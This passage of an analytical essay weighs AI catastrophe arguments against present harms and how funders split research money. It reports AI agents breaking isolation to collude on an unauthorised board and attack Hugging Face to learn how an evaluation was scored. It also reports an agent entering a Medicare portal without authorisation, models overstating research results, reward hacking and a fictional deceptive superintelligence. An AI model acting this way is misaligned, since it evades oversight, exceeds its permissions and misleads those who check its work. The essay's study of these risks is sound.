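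Some researchers have tried to supply the missing step with mathematics. Alexander Turner and colleagues, whose model Thorstad examines, define power as the ability to reach valuable states in the future, and they aim to show that, in a certain sense, most goals favour keeping options open. Suppose an agent can accept shutdown, which leads to one outcome, or stay on and choose among three others. If every ranking of the four outcomes is equally likely, its favourite will be one of the three in 75% of cases, and it will then do better by staying on. If staying on offered 99 outcomes, the figure would be 99%. But developers do not choose a system's goals at random. And an agent that would rather stay on may still be unwilling to harm anyone to do so. Thorstad identified this gap in the informal argument, and he concludes that the theorem does not close it.

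The other route to catastrophe is bad training. Stuart Russell imagines a superintelligent system with the goal of curing cancer as fast as possible, which gives everyone tumours to test its drugs. Smaller cases have already occurred. A simulated agent rewarded for leaving few visibly dry tomatoes learned to put a bucket over its head so that it saw none. Another, which had learned to open chests with keys, began collecting keys and ignoring the chests. Thorstad replies that these examples come from very simple systems, and that some misalignment is unsurprising because even a system that valued green tea slightly too much would count. He gave GPT-4o, by then far from the best model, the same cancer goal and asked whether it would infect everyone. It refused and gave sensible moral reasons.

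That exchange is weaker evidence than the rest of his paper. GPT-4o showed that it knew the acceptable answer to a question about a wildly immoral plan. Only a system's behaviour can show whether it acts on such knowledge during a long task, with a reward at the end and nobody asking about ethics. Thorstad himself lists reasons why testers might miss bad goals, including that a system with such goals would have an incentive to hide them. His objection still matters for research, because if power-seeking depends on how training shapes a system's goals, funders will learn more about the danger from experiments on training than from further proofs about agents in general.

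Swoboda and colleagues also discuss the argument from human frailty, which locates the danger in people's failings rather than in the machine. People do cause much of the danger, and they can do so with AI that has no goals of its own. In one experiment the paper cites, researchers used an AI system built to design medicines to generate thousands of potential chemical weapons, some possibly deadlier than any known. But blaming people does not make a catastrophe less likely, because people will go on being careless and sometimes malicious. The argument is therefore a better reason to redirect research than to reduce it. Researchers would study access to dangerous tools, screening of orders for synthetic genes and the conduct of companies, alongside AI systems' goals.

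### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI agents in a cybersecurity evaluation broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. Sinha (2026), in *Artificial or ‘Super Intelligent’?*, names the incident and Coxon's resignation as the two triggers of September's alarm. METR, an independent evaluator of AI systems, published its findings in August in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*. About 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated from one another had communicated on an unauthorised message board, and about 700 of them joined the attack. Their main motive seemed to be learning how the evaluation was scored, rather than stealing the answers.

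Much of this is an ordinary containment failure. OpenAI ran agents with hacking skills in an environment that leaked, and engineers already know the remedies, such as cutting the connection, limiting each agent's permissions and monitoring what it does. Ordinary law applies too, and in November California sued OpenAI, alleging that the attack was a foreseeable result of inadequate safeguards. Jerry Kaplan, who earned one of the first doctorates in AI in 1979, takes a similar view in *AI Doomers Are Wrong, Says AI Veteran Jerry Kaplan*, an interview by Lehmann (2026). He compares chatbots, but not agents, to a dog that can bark but can't bite, and says the real concerns are cybersecurity and product liability. He calls the fear that AI will come alive, resent its exploitation and wipe out humanity "complete and absolute nonsense". However, Bostrom and MIRI don't predict that, and their argument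 doesn't depend on AI feeling resentment.

Sinha warns that mythological language about AI distorts people's understanding of it and derails policy, and words like "escape" and "rogue" do encourage readers to picture AI as a resentful prisoner. But the break-in was unusual even when described plainly, because faulty software does not normally set up a message board and find several hundred collaborators. If each of 1,200 isolated agents had a 1% chance of attempting an attack, an assessor would expect about 12 attempts, and the chance of 700 would be practically nil. That calculation no longer applied once the agents could communicate, because an idea from one agent could spread to all the others.

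Safety engineers already design against other forms of this problem, which they call common-cause failure, such as a flood that disables a power station's main pump and all its backups. The engineers' methods could therefore cover groups of AI agents if someone first studies how such groups behave. The incident also bears on Thorstad's argument. The agents ignored a boundary to learn about the scoring, which was useful to them. That is more evidence than he would need to grant that AI systems sometimes pursue instrumental goals, but it falls far short of an attempt to disempower humanity.

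The break-in is a bigger problem for the normal-technology view's reliance on slow adoption. It happened during testing, and the victim was a company that had no part in the test. Slow adoption by hospitals and law firms does not protect against accidents inside a developer's own systems.

### Failures that nobody can undo

Aviation became safe partly because investigators learned from crashes. The exceptional-risk camp says that a superintelligence that escaped control would leave no one to investigate. One answer is that small failures will come before large ones, so developers can learn from them. The break-in at Hugging Face is a good example of a failure that people survived and studied. Whether the lessons carry over depends on how much the next system resembles the last. Similarly, a trial of one drug isn't enough to support conclusions about a stronger compound that the same company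 plans to make.

*AI 2027*, a scenario published by the AI Futures Project in April 2025, describes the worst case for learning by trial and error. Pinker (2026) retells its darker ending in *Will We All Go Together When We Go?*. A superintelligent AI behaves well until "it looks like alignment was solved", cures most diseases and ends poverty. Then, in 2030, it kills nearly everyone with biological weapons because people have become an obstacle. Because the AI's safety record is excellent until the attack, an assessor who relied on that record would have grown more confident every year.

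Sceptics can fairly object that if a dangerous system would behave well, and bad behaviour is plainly a danger, then no behaviour can count as reassuring and the danger is impossible to disprove. Reassurance would have to come from something other than behaviour, such as the system's internal workings, but Thorstad notes that even current models remain difficult to interpret. Better tools for finding hidden goals would help either side learn that it was wrong, which is a strong reason to fund them. A technology that allows no second try can still be assessed. Nuclear engineers routinely analyse accidents that have never happened, which they can do because they know how a reactor works.

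### Will there be time to step in?

Swoboda and colleagues call another popular argument "checkpoints for intervention". The argument is that people could stop and change course at many points between today's AI and a catastrophe. Developers decide whether to train a model, test it, release it and connect it to other systems, and someone has to supply the chips and the power. In Robbins's satire *Ayn Rand Scores the Alexander-Pinker Brawl* (2026), Steven Pinker treats AI's dependence on human-made chips and electricity as insurance, and Scott Alexander replies that people will hand over the power themselves.

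A checkpoint only helps if someone is monitoring it. On 18 June 2026, an OpenAI agent gained unauthorised access to a data portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. *AI Doom Is Not Cybersecurity* (Korman, 2026) reports that OpenAI told the Australian government 84 days later, on 10 September, in an email to Medicare's public inbox. The government took the portal offline and has found no evidence that the agent reached anyone's personal health records. The harm was small, and nothing about the technology prevented a faster response. But the institution responsible for the portal could not investigate the breach for twelve weeks because it had not been told about it, and a more capable agent could do a great deal of harm in that time.

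Unlike the alarmed public, Korman considers the danger mundane, and he thinks people who warn of extinction make it worse. He quotes Nate Soares, the president of MIRI, who fears a system that could begin with next to nothing and end up holding nuclear weapons. If superintelligence is defined as a system clever enough to bypass any security control, then security is useless against it and only alignment is left to work on. Korman is right that a definition cannot show that such a system will exist. Every system developers have built has limits, and security measures work within them. But this flaw in the argument does not establish his stronger charge, that people who warn of extinction "are the risk". An organisation can secure today's agents while also studying the goals of future ones, and MIRI's fear that security will eventually fail is no reason to neglect it now.

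The checkpoint argument is strongest while AI systems remain weaker than the people and institutions watching them. According to the fifth step in the case for existential risk, this advantage will not last, because a superintelligence would foresee attempts to stop it. The number of early checkpoints therefore matters more than the total, and it depends on whether AI improves gradually or suddenly.

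### Pinker and Alexander on the ceiling

The psychologist Steven Pinker and the psychiatrist and blogger Scott Alexander, a co-author of *AI 2027*, argued publicly about this in autumn 2026. Alexander, annoyed by Pinker's social media posts, challenged him to a debate in September. Pinker (2026) declined in *An Open Letter to Scott Alexander*, saying that debates reward put-downs and dominance. He repeated his view that most AI doom scenarios are preposterous, starting with the paper-clip machine. He had long objected that such scenarios treat intelligence as a quantity that rises from animals through dull and clever humans to an all-knowing machine. He sees an intelligent system as a mechanism that solves some problems well and others badly, and that can learn about the world only by observation and experiment.

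On 6 October, Alexander (2026) replied in *An Open Letter To Steven Pinker On AI* that his argument required nothing so grand. He argues that GPT-6 is more intelligent than GPT-3 in any ordinary sense, that GPT-9 will be more intelligent than GPT-6, and that the series will at some point pass human intelligence. He concedes that progress will eventually level off, but says nobody has a good argument that it will do so just below the human level. He also defends the idea of a general ability. Psychologists have found that mental skills correlate in people, in rats and across animal species, and the AI models that translate best also tend to write the best sonnets and forecast political events most accurately.

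Alexander then reviews Pinker's record on whether AI would keep improving, a question on which Alexander was plainly right. In 2022, when GPT-3 failed to add one trophy to two, Alexander predicted that larger models would overcome such failures and Pinker guessed that they would not. GPT-4 could do the sum. In 2023 Pinker pointed out that chatbots could not infer that someone alive in the morning and the evening was alive in the afternoon, and doubted that they would improve exponentially. Alexander writes that by October 2026 an OpenAI model had solved the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous open question about the mathematics of fluids.

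His examples are weaker against the other half of Pinker's objection. A mind can get further without observation in mathematics than in any other field, so a proof about fluids shows how far reasoning can go when it needs no experiment. A system trying to cure cancer or build a working weapon would still have to run experiments and wait for results. Narayanan's slides draw the same distinction between chess and medical research, which allows for machines that are far better than people at some tasks but slowed by experiments at others. MIRI cites Go, a game like chess, in which AI went within a year from never having beaten a top professional to never losing to one. But MIRI also cites the prediction of protein structures, a problem in biology where AI rapidly overtook people. The AI could learn from decades of laboratory measurements, so the need for experiments may delay AI much less in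 fields where people have already done them.

In November Pinker returned to Alexander's estimates, which put the chance that AI will wipe out humanity between one in five and one in three. Thorstad reproduces an argument by the philosopher Joe Carlsmith that breaks this kind of risk into six stages: people will be able to build powerful AI agents; they will have strong incentives to do so; aligned systems will be much harder to build than misaligned ones that look attractive; some of the misaligned ones will seek power over people; they will end up disempowering all of humanity; and this will be an existential catastrophe. The stages must have an average probability of about 76%, each given the ones before it, to produce a total of one in five, and about 83% to produce one in three. Some of the stages now look nearly certain, so the others could have lower probabilities and still produce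 the same total, and catastrophe could also come by other routes. But someone who gives two of the stages even odds can reach at most 25% this way, which is below Alexander's upper figure, even if they are certain of the other four.

### Can AI do AI research?

Most forecasts of very rapid AI progress depend on recursive self-improvement. Williams (2026), in *The Crazy AI People Are Directionally Correct*, lists it first among three beliefs that many people in AI safety share. They expect AI to automate most of the work of building better AI within a few years, then to surpass the most capable people at virtually every mental task, and soon afterwards to transform the world. Williams points out that each belief combines a claim about direction with a claim about speed and scale. A person can accept that AI will do more and more AI research and still doubt that explosive progress will follow.

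How quickly AI improves at research depends heavily on whether each doubling of its ability takes more or less time than the last. Suppose the first doubling takes a year. If every later doubling takes 20% less time than the one before, any number of doublings will fit into five years. If each takes 20% longer, ten doublings take about 26 years. Physical limits would eventually stop the accelerating series, but possibly not before AI was improving too fast for any institution to intervene. Since nobody knows whether doubling times will shrink or grow, evidence about AI's present ability to do research is unusually valuable.

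The research group Epoch AI tested this ability directly in *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (October 2026). It asked two models to invent a method of training AI as good as a recent human one that they had not seen. After thousands of dollars' worth of experiments, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15% of the human method's gain and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 achieved 2%, and both overstated their results in their write-ups. Two newer models did better without fully solving the task, but they already knew of the method, so their scores are only weak evidence that they can invent one. Kapoor and colleagues report a similar failure in their own tests of long, open-ended research, where expert reviewers "unambiguously" rejected the papers written by AI agents. The agents had done all the engineering but could not turn it into research that experts would accept.

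Kapoor and colleagues see a "growing chasm" between tasks whose results a computer can check and tasks that call for judgement. If they are right, the work that still needs people will limit overall speed. If coding and experiments take up 80% of a team's time and AI cuts this to nothing, the team will work five times as fast, but no faster until AI can take over some of the remaining 20%. A fivefold speedup would still be an enormous change, and nobody has shown that the chasm is permanent.

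METR's *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (November 2026) gives a reason to assess AI differently from other technologies. Pretraining loss measures how badly a model predicts text it has not seen before, so lower is better. OpenAI had published its record of this loss on its own computer code, and METR calculated that the loss had fallen about seven times faster since early 2026 than from 2022 through 2025. Standard scaling laws, which relate loss to the computing power and data used in training, would have suggested a slowdown. In its own post about the data, OpenAI said that AI could conceivably bring an avalanche of advances in pretraining as soon as 2027.

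These results are compatible. Epoch AI tested whether a model could invent a method largely on its own, while OpenAI's record reflects everything the company did, including its researchers' ideas, the computing power it bought and the help its staff got from AI. The faster fall is therefore strong evidence that progress in training has sped up, but only weak evidence that AI caused the change. It is also evidence against predictions that this progress would be slowing by now. To detect a feedback loop, outsiders would need to know how much of each improvement came from AI and whether the next one arrived sooner. METR's sevenfold figure measures a single change of pace, which one good human idea could also have produced.

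## How should an uncertain catastrophe count when research effort is divided?

Funders have to divide their money before anyone knows whether AI is starting to speed up its own development. Economists usually handle such uncertainty by calculating expected value, which means multiplying the value of each possible outcome by its probability and adding the results.

Suppose a foundation can fund only one of two equally expensive programmes. Programme A will certainly prevent 2,000 deaths, say by finding faults in AI systems that hospitals already use. Programme B is research that slightly lowers the chance of an AI catastrophe killing 800 million people, about a tenth of everyone alive. If B lowers that chance by one in a million, it saves 800 lives in expectation, and A is the better choice. If B lowers it by ten in a million, it saves 8,000 lives in expectation and is four times as good as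 A. The two programmes are equally good if B lowers the chance by 2.5 in a million.

Nobody can measure a difference that small, such as a fall in risk from 5% to 4.99975%, because history runs only once. The calculation is easy, but its result depends on a number the foundation has to guess. If it guesses one in 100,000 and the true figure is less than a quarter of that, it has picked the worse programme.

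The size of a risk is also a poor guide to the value of researching it. If a catastrophe had a 50% chance of happening and research could do nothing about it, the research would be a waste of money. If the chance were one in a thousand and a research programme could halve it, the programme would save 400,000 lives in expectation. The amount by which research could reduce the risk often matters more than whether the risk is 1% or 20%.

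### Why the choice is seldom all or nothing

Few funders have to choose between just two programmes. In *Philanthropic Cause Prioritization*, Oehlsen (2024) explains how Open Philanthropy, a large American funder now called Coefficient Giving, divided its money for global health. It aimed to fund the most cost-effective work first, and to move money whenever another dollar would do more good in a different field. Her example compares malaria with childhood cancer. In 2019, malaria killed 387,000 people under 20 in sub-Saharan Africa, while cancers and other tumours killed about 7,420 in high-income countries. A year's preventive malaria drugs cost $5 to $6.50 per child. A funder would start with malaria and, if it had enough money, begin funding cancer work too once another dollar spent on malaria would save no more children than a dollar spent on cancer.

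This method works because researchers tend to solve the easier problems first, so each extra dollar achieves less than the one before. Cotton-Barratt, writing for Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, argues that in a field with many different problems, benefits grow roughly with the logarithm of spending, so each doubling of the budget adds about the same amount of good. New drug approvals in the United States fit this pattern, because they have risen roughly in a straight line while research spending has grown exponentially. Cotton-Barratt presents the rule as a first approximation. Returns may be higher than it predicts in a new field and lower in a nearly exhausted one.

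Suppose returns are logarithmic, so that spending *p* on research into present harms and *c* on research into catastrophe does *u* ln *p* + *v* ln *c* of good in total. The weights *u* and *v* measure how much expected good doubling each budget would do, so *v* already includes the probability of the catastrophe. One more dollar adds *u*/*p* in the first field and *v*/*c* in the second. The best split makes these equal, which means *p*/*c* = *u*/*v*, and both fields get some money as long as both weights are positive. With $100 million and weights of 3 and 1, present-harms research gets $75 million and catastrophe research gets $25 million. If the funder then decides that the catastrophe is ten times less likely, catastrophe research gets about $3 million. If the funder instead decides that it is ten times more likely, catastrophe research gets about $77 million.

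How much money moves depends on how quickly returns diminish. *Pareto distributed opportunities imply isoelastic utility*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, notes that Open Philanthropy thinks of returns to grants "as logarithmic by default" and suggests that this may be partly for convenience. It also reports that Open Philanthropy assumed more slowly diminishing returns for GiveWell, a charity evaluator whose recommendations it funds. Under that assumption, weights of 3 and 1 would send about 95% of the money to present harms, compared with 75% under logarithmic returns. Two funders who agree about the danger from superintelligence could therefore divide their budgets very differently.

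When Open Philanthropy could not estimate returns directly, it asked how important a problem was, how neglected, and how tractable, meaning how much progress more effort would bring. Neglectedness matters because a new funder adds to what others already spend. Suppose others spend $150 million on present harms and $10 million on catastrophe, and a newcomer has $100 million to give. If present harms have a weight of 3 and catastrophe a weight of 1, the best division of the combined $260 million is $195 million for present harms and $65 million for catastrophe. The newcomer should therefore give $45 million to present harms and $55 million to catastrophe, which gets more of the new money despite its lower weight because others spend so little on it.

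But extra money does not necessarily do more good in a field with a small budget. *Is neglectedness a strong predictor of marginal impact* argues that diminishing returns alone do not make neglected causes better at the margin, and that they may be less common than people assume. A field may be neglected because nobody knows how to make progress in it, which was Andrew Ng's complaint about safety research in 2015. It may also need a large laboratory before it produces anything, in which case the first few million dollars would achieve almost nothing.

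Ambartsoumean and Yampolskiy object to treating research priorities as a contest. They see "a false appearance of scarcity" in this debate because safety work also helps with other problems. Some of it does, and a funder should count both benefits. But researchers' time is still limited, since a doctoral student can write only one thesis. The objection is stronger as a claim that money for catastrophe research need not come from research on present harms.

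Gan (2026), in *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, examines two other sources, using a model of an AI company that divides its computing power among research on more capable models, safety research, and customers. Taking computing power from capability research delays both better models and the day when that research finishes and frees its computing power. If customers could use the freed computing power immediately, Gan finds it cheaper to support safety research by serving customers less now. Otherwise, slowing capability research is cheaper. Safety research should also come early, because its findings then reduce the danger for longer. In one version of the model, taking computing power from customers lowers the chance of catastrophe from 75% to 51%, and in another from 25% to 14%. Gan built these scenarios from judgements of risk, so they are useful for comparing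 the sources but are not evidence of how much safety research would achieve.

### Paying to find out

A funder can also spend money on reducing its uncertainty. Suppose the foundation thinks programme B is equally likely to lower the chance of catastrophe by one in a million or by one in 100,000. On average B would save 4,400 lives, so the foundation should choose it over A. If a study could first reveal which figure was right, the foundation would have an equal chance of choosing A and saving 2,000 lives or choosing B and saving 8,000. The study would therefore raise the average to 5,000, a gain of 600 lives. If the lives each programme saves fall in proportion to its funding, the foundation should be willing to spend up to 12% of its budget on the study.

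The study would be worthless if both possible figures were above 2.5 in a million, because the foundation would choose B whatever the result. Research that reduces uncertainty is valuable only when the answer could change what somebody does. No study will detect a one-in-a-million effect, but researchers could test whether a method works at all, for example by planting a harmful goal in an AI system and seeing whether a second team can find it. Repeated failure would be a good reason to lower the estimate for any programme that relies on finding such goals.

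### How much would the numbers justify?

Jones (2025), in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, applies expected value to the whole American economy. US government agencies value preventing one death at about $10 million. By that standard, removing a 1% risk of death is worth $100,000 per person, which is more than the country produces per person in a year. How much to spend then depends on how well the spending works. Jones, an economist at Stanford, derives this condition:

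*s*/(1 − *s*) = effectiveness × risk × value of life

Here *s* is the share of income spent on reducing the risk. Effectiveness is the percentage by which the risk falls when spending rises by 1%, and the value of life is measured in years of consumption. With cautious values of 0.01 for effectiveness, 1% for the risk and 180 for the value of life, the right-hand side is 1.8%, so the best share is a little under 1.8% of income.

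Jones then ran 10 million simulations with a range of values for each quantity. On average, the best share was 8.1% of GDP, but in a third of the runs it was zero. In his main case the best share is 15.8%, and it falls to zero if research is five times less effective than he assumes. He measures effectiveness as the fraction of the removable risk that would disappear if the country spent a year's GDP on the problem. In the simulations, this fraction is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 99%. No country has ever tried anything similar, so Jones had to choose this range without data, and the 8.1% depends heavily on it. He told Gilson (2026) that he could not say exactly what the right number was, only that it was "way bigger than anything we're spending now".

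Growiec and Prettner reach an even stronger conclusion in *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025). They calculate that a planner acting for everyone would give up at least 10% of consumption every year to avoid a risk of only about 1%. But they assume that these payments guarantee a good outcome. A research programme can't guarantee one, so their figure is the most that complete safety would be worth, not a sensible research budget.

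Jones's main calculation counts only people who are alive now, so it avoids the old objection that such arguments rely on trillions of people who may never exist. Also counting one future generation as large as the present population raises the best share in his main case from 15.8% to 29.5%. Whether to count them is an ethical question, and Thorstad notes that some philosophers deny that improving the lives of people who would otherwise never exist makes the world better.

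### What the forecasters expect

Between 19 May and 10 June 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute surveyed AI experts, members of the public, and "superforecasters", people with excellent records of predicting events. It asked about a catastrophe in which more than 10% of the world's population dies within five years, roughly the scale of the one in programme B. *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* reports that if AI progress is slow, the median expert sees a 1% chance of AI causing such a catastrophe by 2050 and a 2% chance by 2100. If AI can match or surpass the best humans at nearly everything by 2030, the figures are 5% and 10%.

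At a risk of 2%, programme B breaks even with A if it removes 1/8,000 of the danger. At 10%, it needs to remove only 1/40,000. The forecasters did not estimate how much of the danger any programme would remove, although supporters of safety research could reasonably say that these fractions look easy to achieve.

The institute also asked about much smaller disasters. The median expert gave a 62% chance that by 2050 an AI-driven event would kill at least 50 people or do $100 billion of damage. Superforecasters gave 70% and the public 35%. A 62% chance of 50 deaths is 31 expected deaths, whereas a 1% chance of 800 million deaths is 8 million. A funder who trusts both forecasts and compares expected deaths will give the rare disaster far more weight than the likely one, so it matters a great deal whether the 1% forecast should be trusted.

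### Are the probabilities good enough to use?

Narayanan and Kapoor's *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* (2024) argues that governments should not act on estimates of existential risk from AI. An insurer can estimate a driver's risk from thousands of similar drivers, but nothing similar to extinction by AI has ever happened. The blogger titotal, in *Eight reasons that existential risk estimates are so uncertain*, adds that extrapolating from deaths AI has already caused would probably give a very low figure that applied only to current AI. Astronomers can estimate the risk from large asteroids because they have observed thousands of small impacts and understand the physics, but AI researchers have no comparable theory. According to Narayanan and Kapoor, that leaves only judgement, or "feelings dressed up as numbers".

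Narayanan and Kapoor argue that a forecaster's record can't show whose judgement to trust. Suppose one forecaster always gives the true probability of an event, and another does the same but never goes below 1%. The second will overestimate a one-in-a-million risk ten thousandfold. Yet these errors hardly affect an overall score. Narayanan and Kapoor calculate that, on one common scoring rule, it would take about a hundred million forecasts to show reliably that the first forecaster was better.

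Forecasters disagree about how likely AI is to cause a catastrophe. In a tournament that the Forecasting Research Institute ran in 2022, the median AI expert put the chance of extinction from AI by 2100 at 3%, and the median superforecaster put it at 0.38%. Participants argued for months and could earn money for changing other people's minds, but few changed their own. *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* describes another attempt at persuasion, among 22 people who disagreed about the risk. The worried participants predicted a 20% chance of existential catastrophe by 2100, about 170 times the sceptics' prediction of 0.12%.

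Narayanan and Kapoor's argument is strongest against laws that restrict people's freedom, because they think a government owes those people a justification they could reasonably accept. They don't object to companies and other private decision makers using forecasts. A foundation can therefore accept most of their essay and still consult forecasts when it makes grants. A public research council is a harder case, since it spends taxpayers' money but forbids nothing. Narayanan and Kapoor want governments to choose policies that would help even if the risk were negligible. One reader replied that the policies should also help if the risk is high.

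Molly Hickman, then at the forecasting site Metaculus and previously at the Forecasting Research Institute, answered Narayanan and Kapoor in *A case for nuanced risk assessment* (2024). She pointed out that people who refuse to give probabilities still make forecasts, only vaguer ones. Narayanan and Kapoor, for example, wrote that restricting AI would probably increase existential risk, and she asked by how much. She also thought the details of the estimates mattered less than the events that would change them. As an example of useful updating, she cited Metaculus forecasts of a Russian invasion of Ukraine, which rose from 34% in mid-December 2021 to 70% about two weeks before the invasion. But that question was settled within weeks, so the example shows little about forecasts of extinction.

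Another of Hickman's examples shows, probably unintentionally, that putting a number on a risk can expose a mistake that the words "very unlikely" would hide. She imagines a sceptic who puts the existential risk from AI at one in a million. The sceptic also sees a 1% chance of an AI-enabled cyberattack that shuts down the American power grid for a day, and would raise the risk estimate to one in a thousand if that happened. These estimates are inconsistent, because a 1% chance of a one-in-a-thousand risk is already one in 100,000, ten times the sceptic's total.

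The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* has since examined the first 38 questions from the 2022 tournament whose answers are known. Forecasters' accuracy on these questions had almost no correlation with their beliefs about long-term risks, which supports Narayanan and Kapoor's main point that a good record does not show whose estimate of extinction to believe. But the paper weakens their further claim that anyone who insists on using such estimates should prefer the superforecasters' lower ones. The superforecasters were no more accurate overall than the experts, and they underestimated AI progress more. AI reached gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, an outcome to which the superforecasters had given a 2.3% chance and the experts 8.6%.

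### Rules that need no reliable probabilities

When informed people's estimates differ by a factor of 170, a funder may prefer a rule that doesn't use them. The best-known such rule is the precautionary principle. In the Rio Declaration of 1992, governments agreed that a lack of full scientific certainty was no reason to postpone cost-effective measures against serious or irreversible environmental damage. Stronger versions require whoever wants to introduce a technology to prove that it is safe. In *Laws of Fear* (2005), the legal scholar Cass Sunstein gave the standard objection that the strong principle forbids every option, because precautions also carry risks. Slowing AI might delay a cure for a disease, for example. The Rio version avoids this objection and still rules out waiting for proof of danger before funding any research on superintelligence. But a funder has to work out which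 measures are cost-effective, and that requires the disputed probability estimates.

Another rule, maximin, is to choose the option whose worst outcome is least bad. The economist John Harsanyi objected in 1975 that nobody could live by it. Someone with a dull job in New York would have to refuse a much better one in Chicago because the plane might crash. In the foundation's case, maximin favours programme A over research on superintelligence, programme B. Extinction, the worst outcome, could happen under either programme, and A would also mean 2,000 fewer deaths. Maximin supports B only if B can rule out the catastrophe, so it is a better argument for a ban on superintelligence than for research.

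A rule related to maximin minimises the largest possible loss. *Statistical foundations for worldview diversification* works through a case with two cause areas, in which a decision maker who relies on a best estimate puts all the money into one, while a decision maker who follows this rule splits it equally. Equal shares depend on how someone lists the causes. Superintelligence gets half the budget if the only other cause is present harms, but a third if present harms are divided into fraud and bias, even though the danger from superintelligence is the same.

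Open Philanthropy, now called Coefficient Giving, compared health and income grants in a single unit but handled catastrophic risks separately. It still divides its money among broad outlooks that differ in their values and in the evidence they rely on. Its *Worldview diversification* explains that the funder is unsure which outlook is most promising and is large enough to support several. In an earlier post, it acknowledged a case for simply acting on its best guess. Dividing the money protects the funder from being completely wrong, but someone must still decide how much each outlook gets.

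Other critics accept expected value for ordinary risks but refuse to let tiny probabilities of huge stakes dominate decisions. In Bostrom's *Pascal's Mugging* (2009), a mugger who has forgotten his weapon asks Blaise Pascal for his wallet and promises him an enormous reward the next day. However little Pascal believes him, the mugger can promise a reward so large that handing over the wallet has the higher expected value. Philosophers call following expected value to this conclusion "fanaticism". Narayanan and Kapoor see the same flaw in arguments that treat extinction as almost infinitely bad, and compare them with Pascal's own wager on the existence of God.

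The obvious remedy, ignoring any probability below some threshold, makes the answer depend on how people divide up the work. A funder who ignores anything smaller than one in 100,000 would reject a thousand projects that each lower the chance of catastrophe by one in a million, although together they would lower it by one in a thousand and save 800,000 lives in expectation. Nick Beckstead and Teruji Thomas prove in *A Paradox for Tiny Probabilities and Enormous Values* (2024) that every decision rule must either accept fanatical gambles, sometimes pass up an arbitrarily large gain to avoid a tiny increase in risk, or allow one option to beat a second and the second to beat a third without the first beating the third.

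The tiny effect of one programme does not make the case for superintelligence research a Pascal's mugging. The forecasters' 1% to 10% is not a tiny probability, and a single nurse in a vaccination campaign also makes very little difference to an epidemic, but there is good evidence that vaccines work. Pascal's only reason to believe the mugger is the size of the promised reward. A funder would be in the same position if it raised its estimate of programme B's effect because 800 million lives were at stake. It can check for this by asking whether its estimate would stay the same if the catastrophe were much smaller.

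### Does fear add anything?

In *Perception of Risk* (1987), the psychologist Paul Slovic reported that members of the League of Women Voters and a group of students both ranked nuclear power as the riskiest of 30 activities and technologies, while experts ranked it twentieth. The experts' judgements followed the number of deaths a year fairly closely, but the other groups also responded to what Slovic called dread. People dread a hazard more if they cannot control it, did not choose it, and think it could kill many people at once. They also worry more about hazards that are new and poorly understood. Superintelligence has all these features, so people would probably fear it more than its expected deaths justify, even if the forecasts were exactly right.

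Sunstein described a related problem in *Probability Neglect* (2002): strong emotion makes people think about the worst outcome and forget how unlikely it is. He cited an experiment in which Yuval Rottenstreich and Christopher Hsee asked people how much they would pay to avoid various risks. To avoid losing $20, the typical person would pay $1 if the chance was 1% and $18 if it was 99%. To avoid a painful electric shock, the figures were $7 and $10. People would pay only about 43% more to avoid the shock when it was 99 times as likely. A funder who thought this way about extinction would give nearly the same amount whether the risk was 0.1% or 10%.

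Fear can also be too weak. In his work on "psychic numbing", Slovic later found that people's concern does not grow in proportion to the number of victims and can even fall as that number rises. Nobody is 400,000 times more afraid of 800 million deaths than of 2,000. Most of the voters who told The Argument that extinction was likely also did not list AI among their most important issues, which is hard to explain if they fear it too much.

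In *Risk, Technology, and Moral Emotions* (2018), the philosopher Sabine Roeser argues that fear, sympathy and indignation help people notice things that a count of expected deaths leaves out, such as whether those in danger agreed to the risk and whether somebody else gets the benefits. She accepts that emotions can mislead, and wants people to examine them critically, as they would any other judgement. On her account, a person who is angry that a few companies are taking risks with everyone's lives has noticed a real moral problem, even if she has no idea how large the risk is.

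If Roeser is right, fear can be a legitimate reason to change how much a death counts, but it isn't evidence of how likely the death is. A foundation might count a death double if it came from a danger people never agreed to. Doing this only for the catastrophe would lower the break-even point between the two programmes from 2.5 in a million to 1.25 in a million. But the patients in programme A never agreed to faulty hospital software either, and counting their deaths double too would return the break-even point to 2.5 in a million.

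## What happened when fear shaped research on other technologies?

Several times in the past fifty years, fear of a catastrophe has led scientists or governments to restrict research. Biologists paused some gene-splicing experiments in 1974, and the leaders of American nanotechnology later distanced themselves from self-replicating machines. The US government stopped paying for certain experiments on viruses, and in 2024 a group of scientists asked everyone, including themselves, not to build mirror-image bacteria. These four cases are too few and too famous to show how often such fears are right, but we can learn from them what people gave up by acting on their fears and who was able to act.

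### Recombinant DNA

In the early 1970s, biologists learned to join genes from one organism to the DNA of another and copy the resulting recombinant DNA in bacteria. They usually used *Escherichia coli*, which also lives in the human gut. Scientists worried that genes for cancer or drug resistance would cross between species and escape from the laboratory, according to *Asilomar, Gene Cloning's Origins, and Its Commercial Fate* (2025). One of the experiments that increased this worry also encouraged entrepreneurs.

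The alarm about recombinant DNA came from people in the field. In April 1974 the biochemist Paul Berg brought seven scientists together at MIT, including James Watson, a co-discoverer of DNA's structure. In July they published a letter asking for a moratorium on the experiments they thought most dangerous until an international conference could assess the hazards. Time's *Doomsday* lists these as experiments involving animal tumour viruses and those that made bacteria more toxic or more resistant to drugs. According to the National Library of Medicine's *Recombinant DNA Technologies and Researchers' Responsibilities, 1973-1980*, many scientists protested, but everyone complied with what it calls the first voluntary moratorium in the history of science.

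The conference met in February 1975 at Asilomar in California, with about 140 scientists and a few lawyers. People often cite it as a model of how scientists can govern themselves. The historian Luis Campos calls it "incredibly messy and human" in an interview for *No one's sure if synthetic mirror life will kill us all* (Ornes, 2026). Nobel laureates argued on both sides, and the talks left out the people the technology might affect. Campos says the participants started on guidelines only after the lawyers mentioned liability and laboratory leaks.

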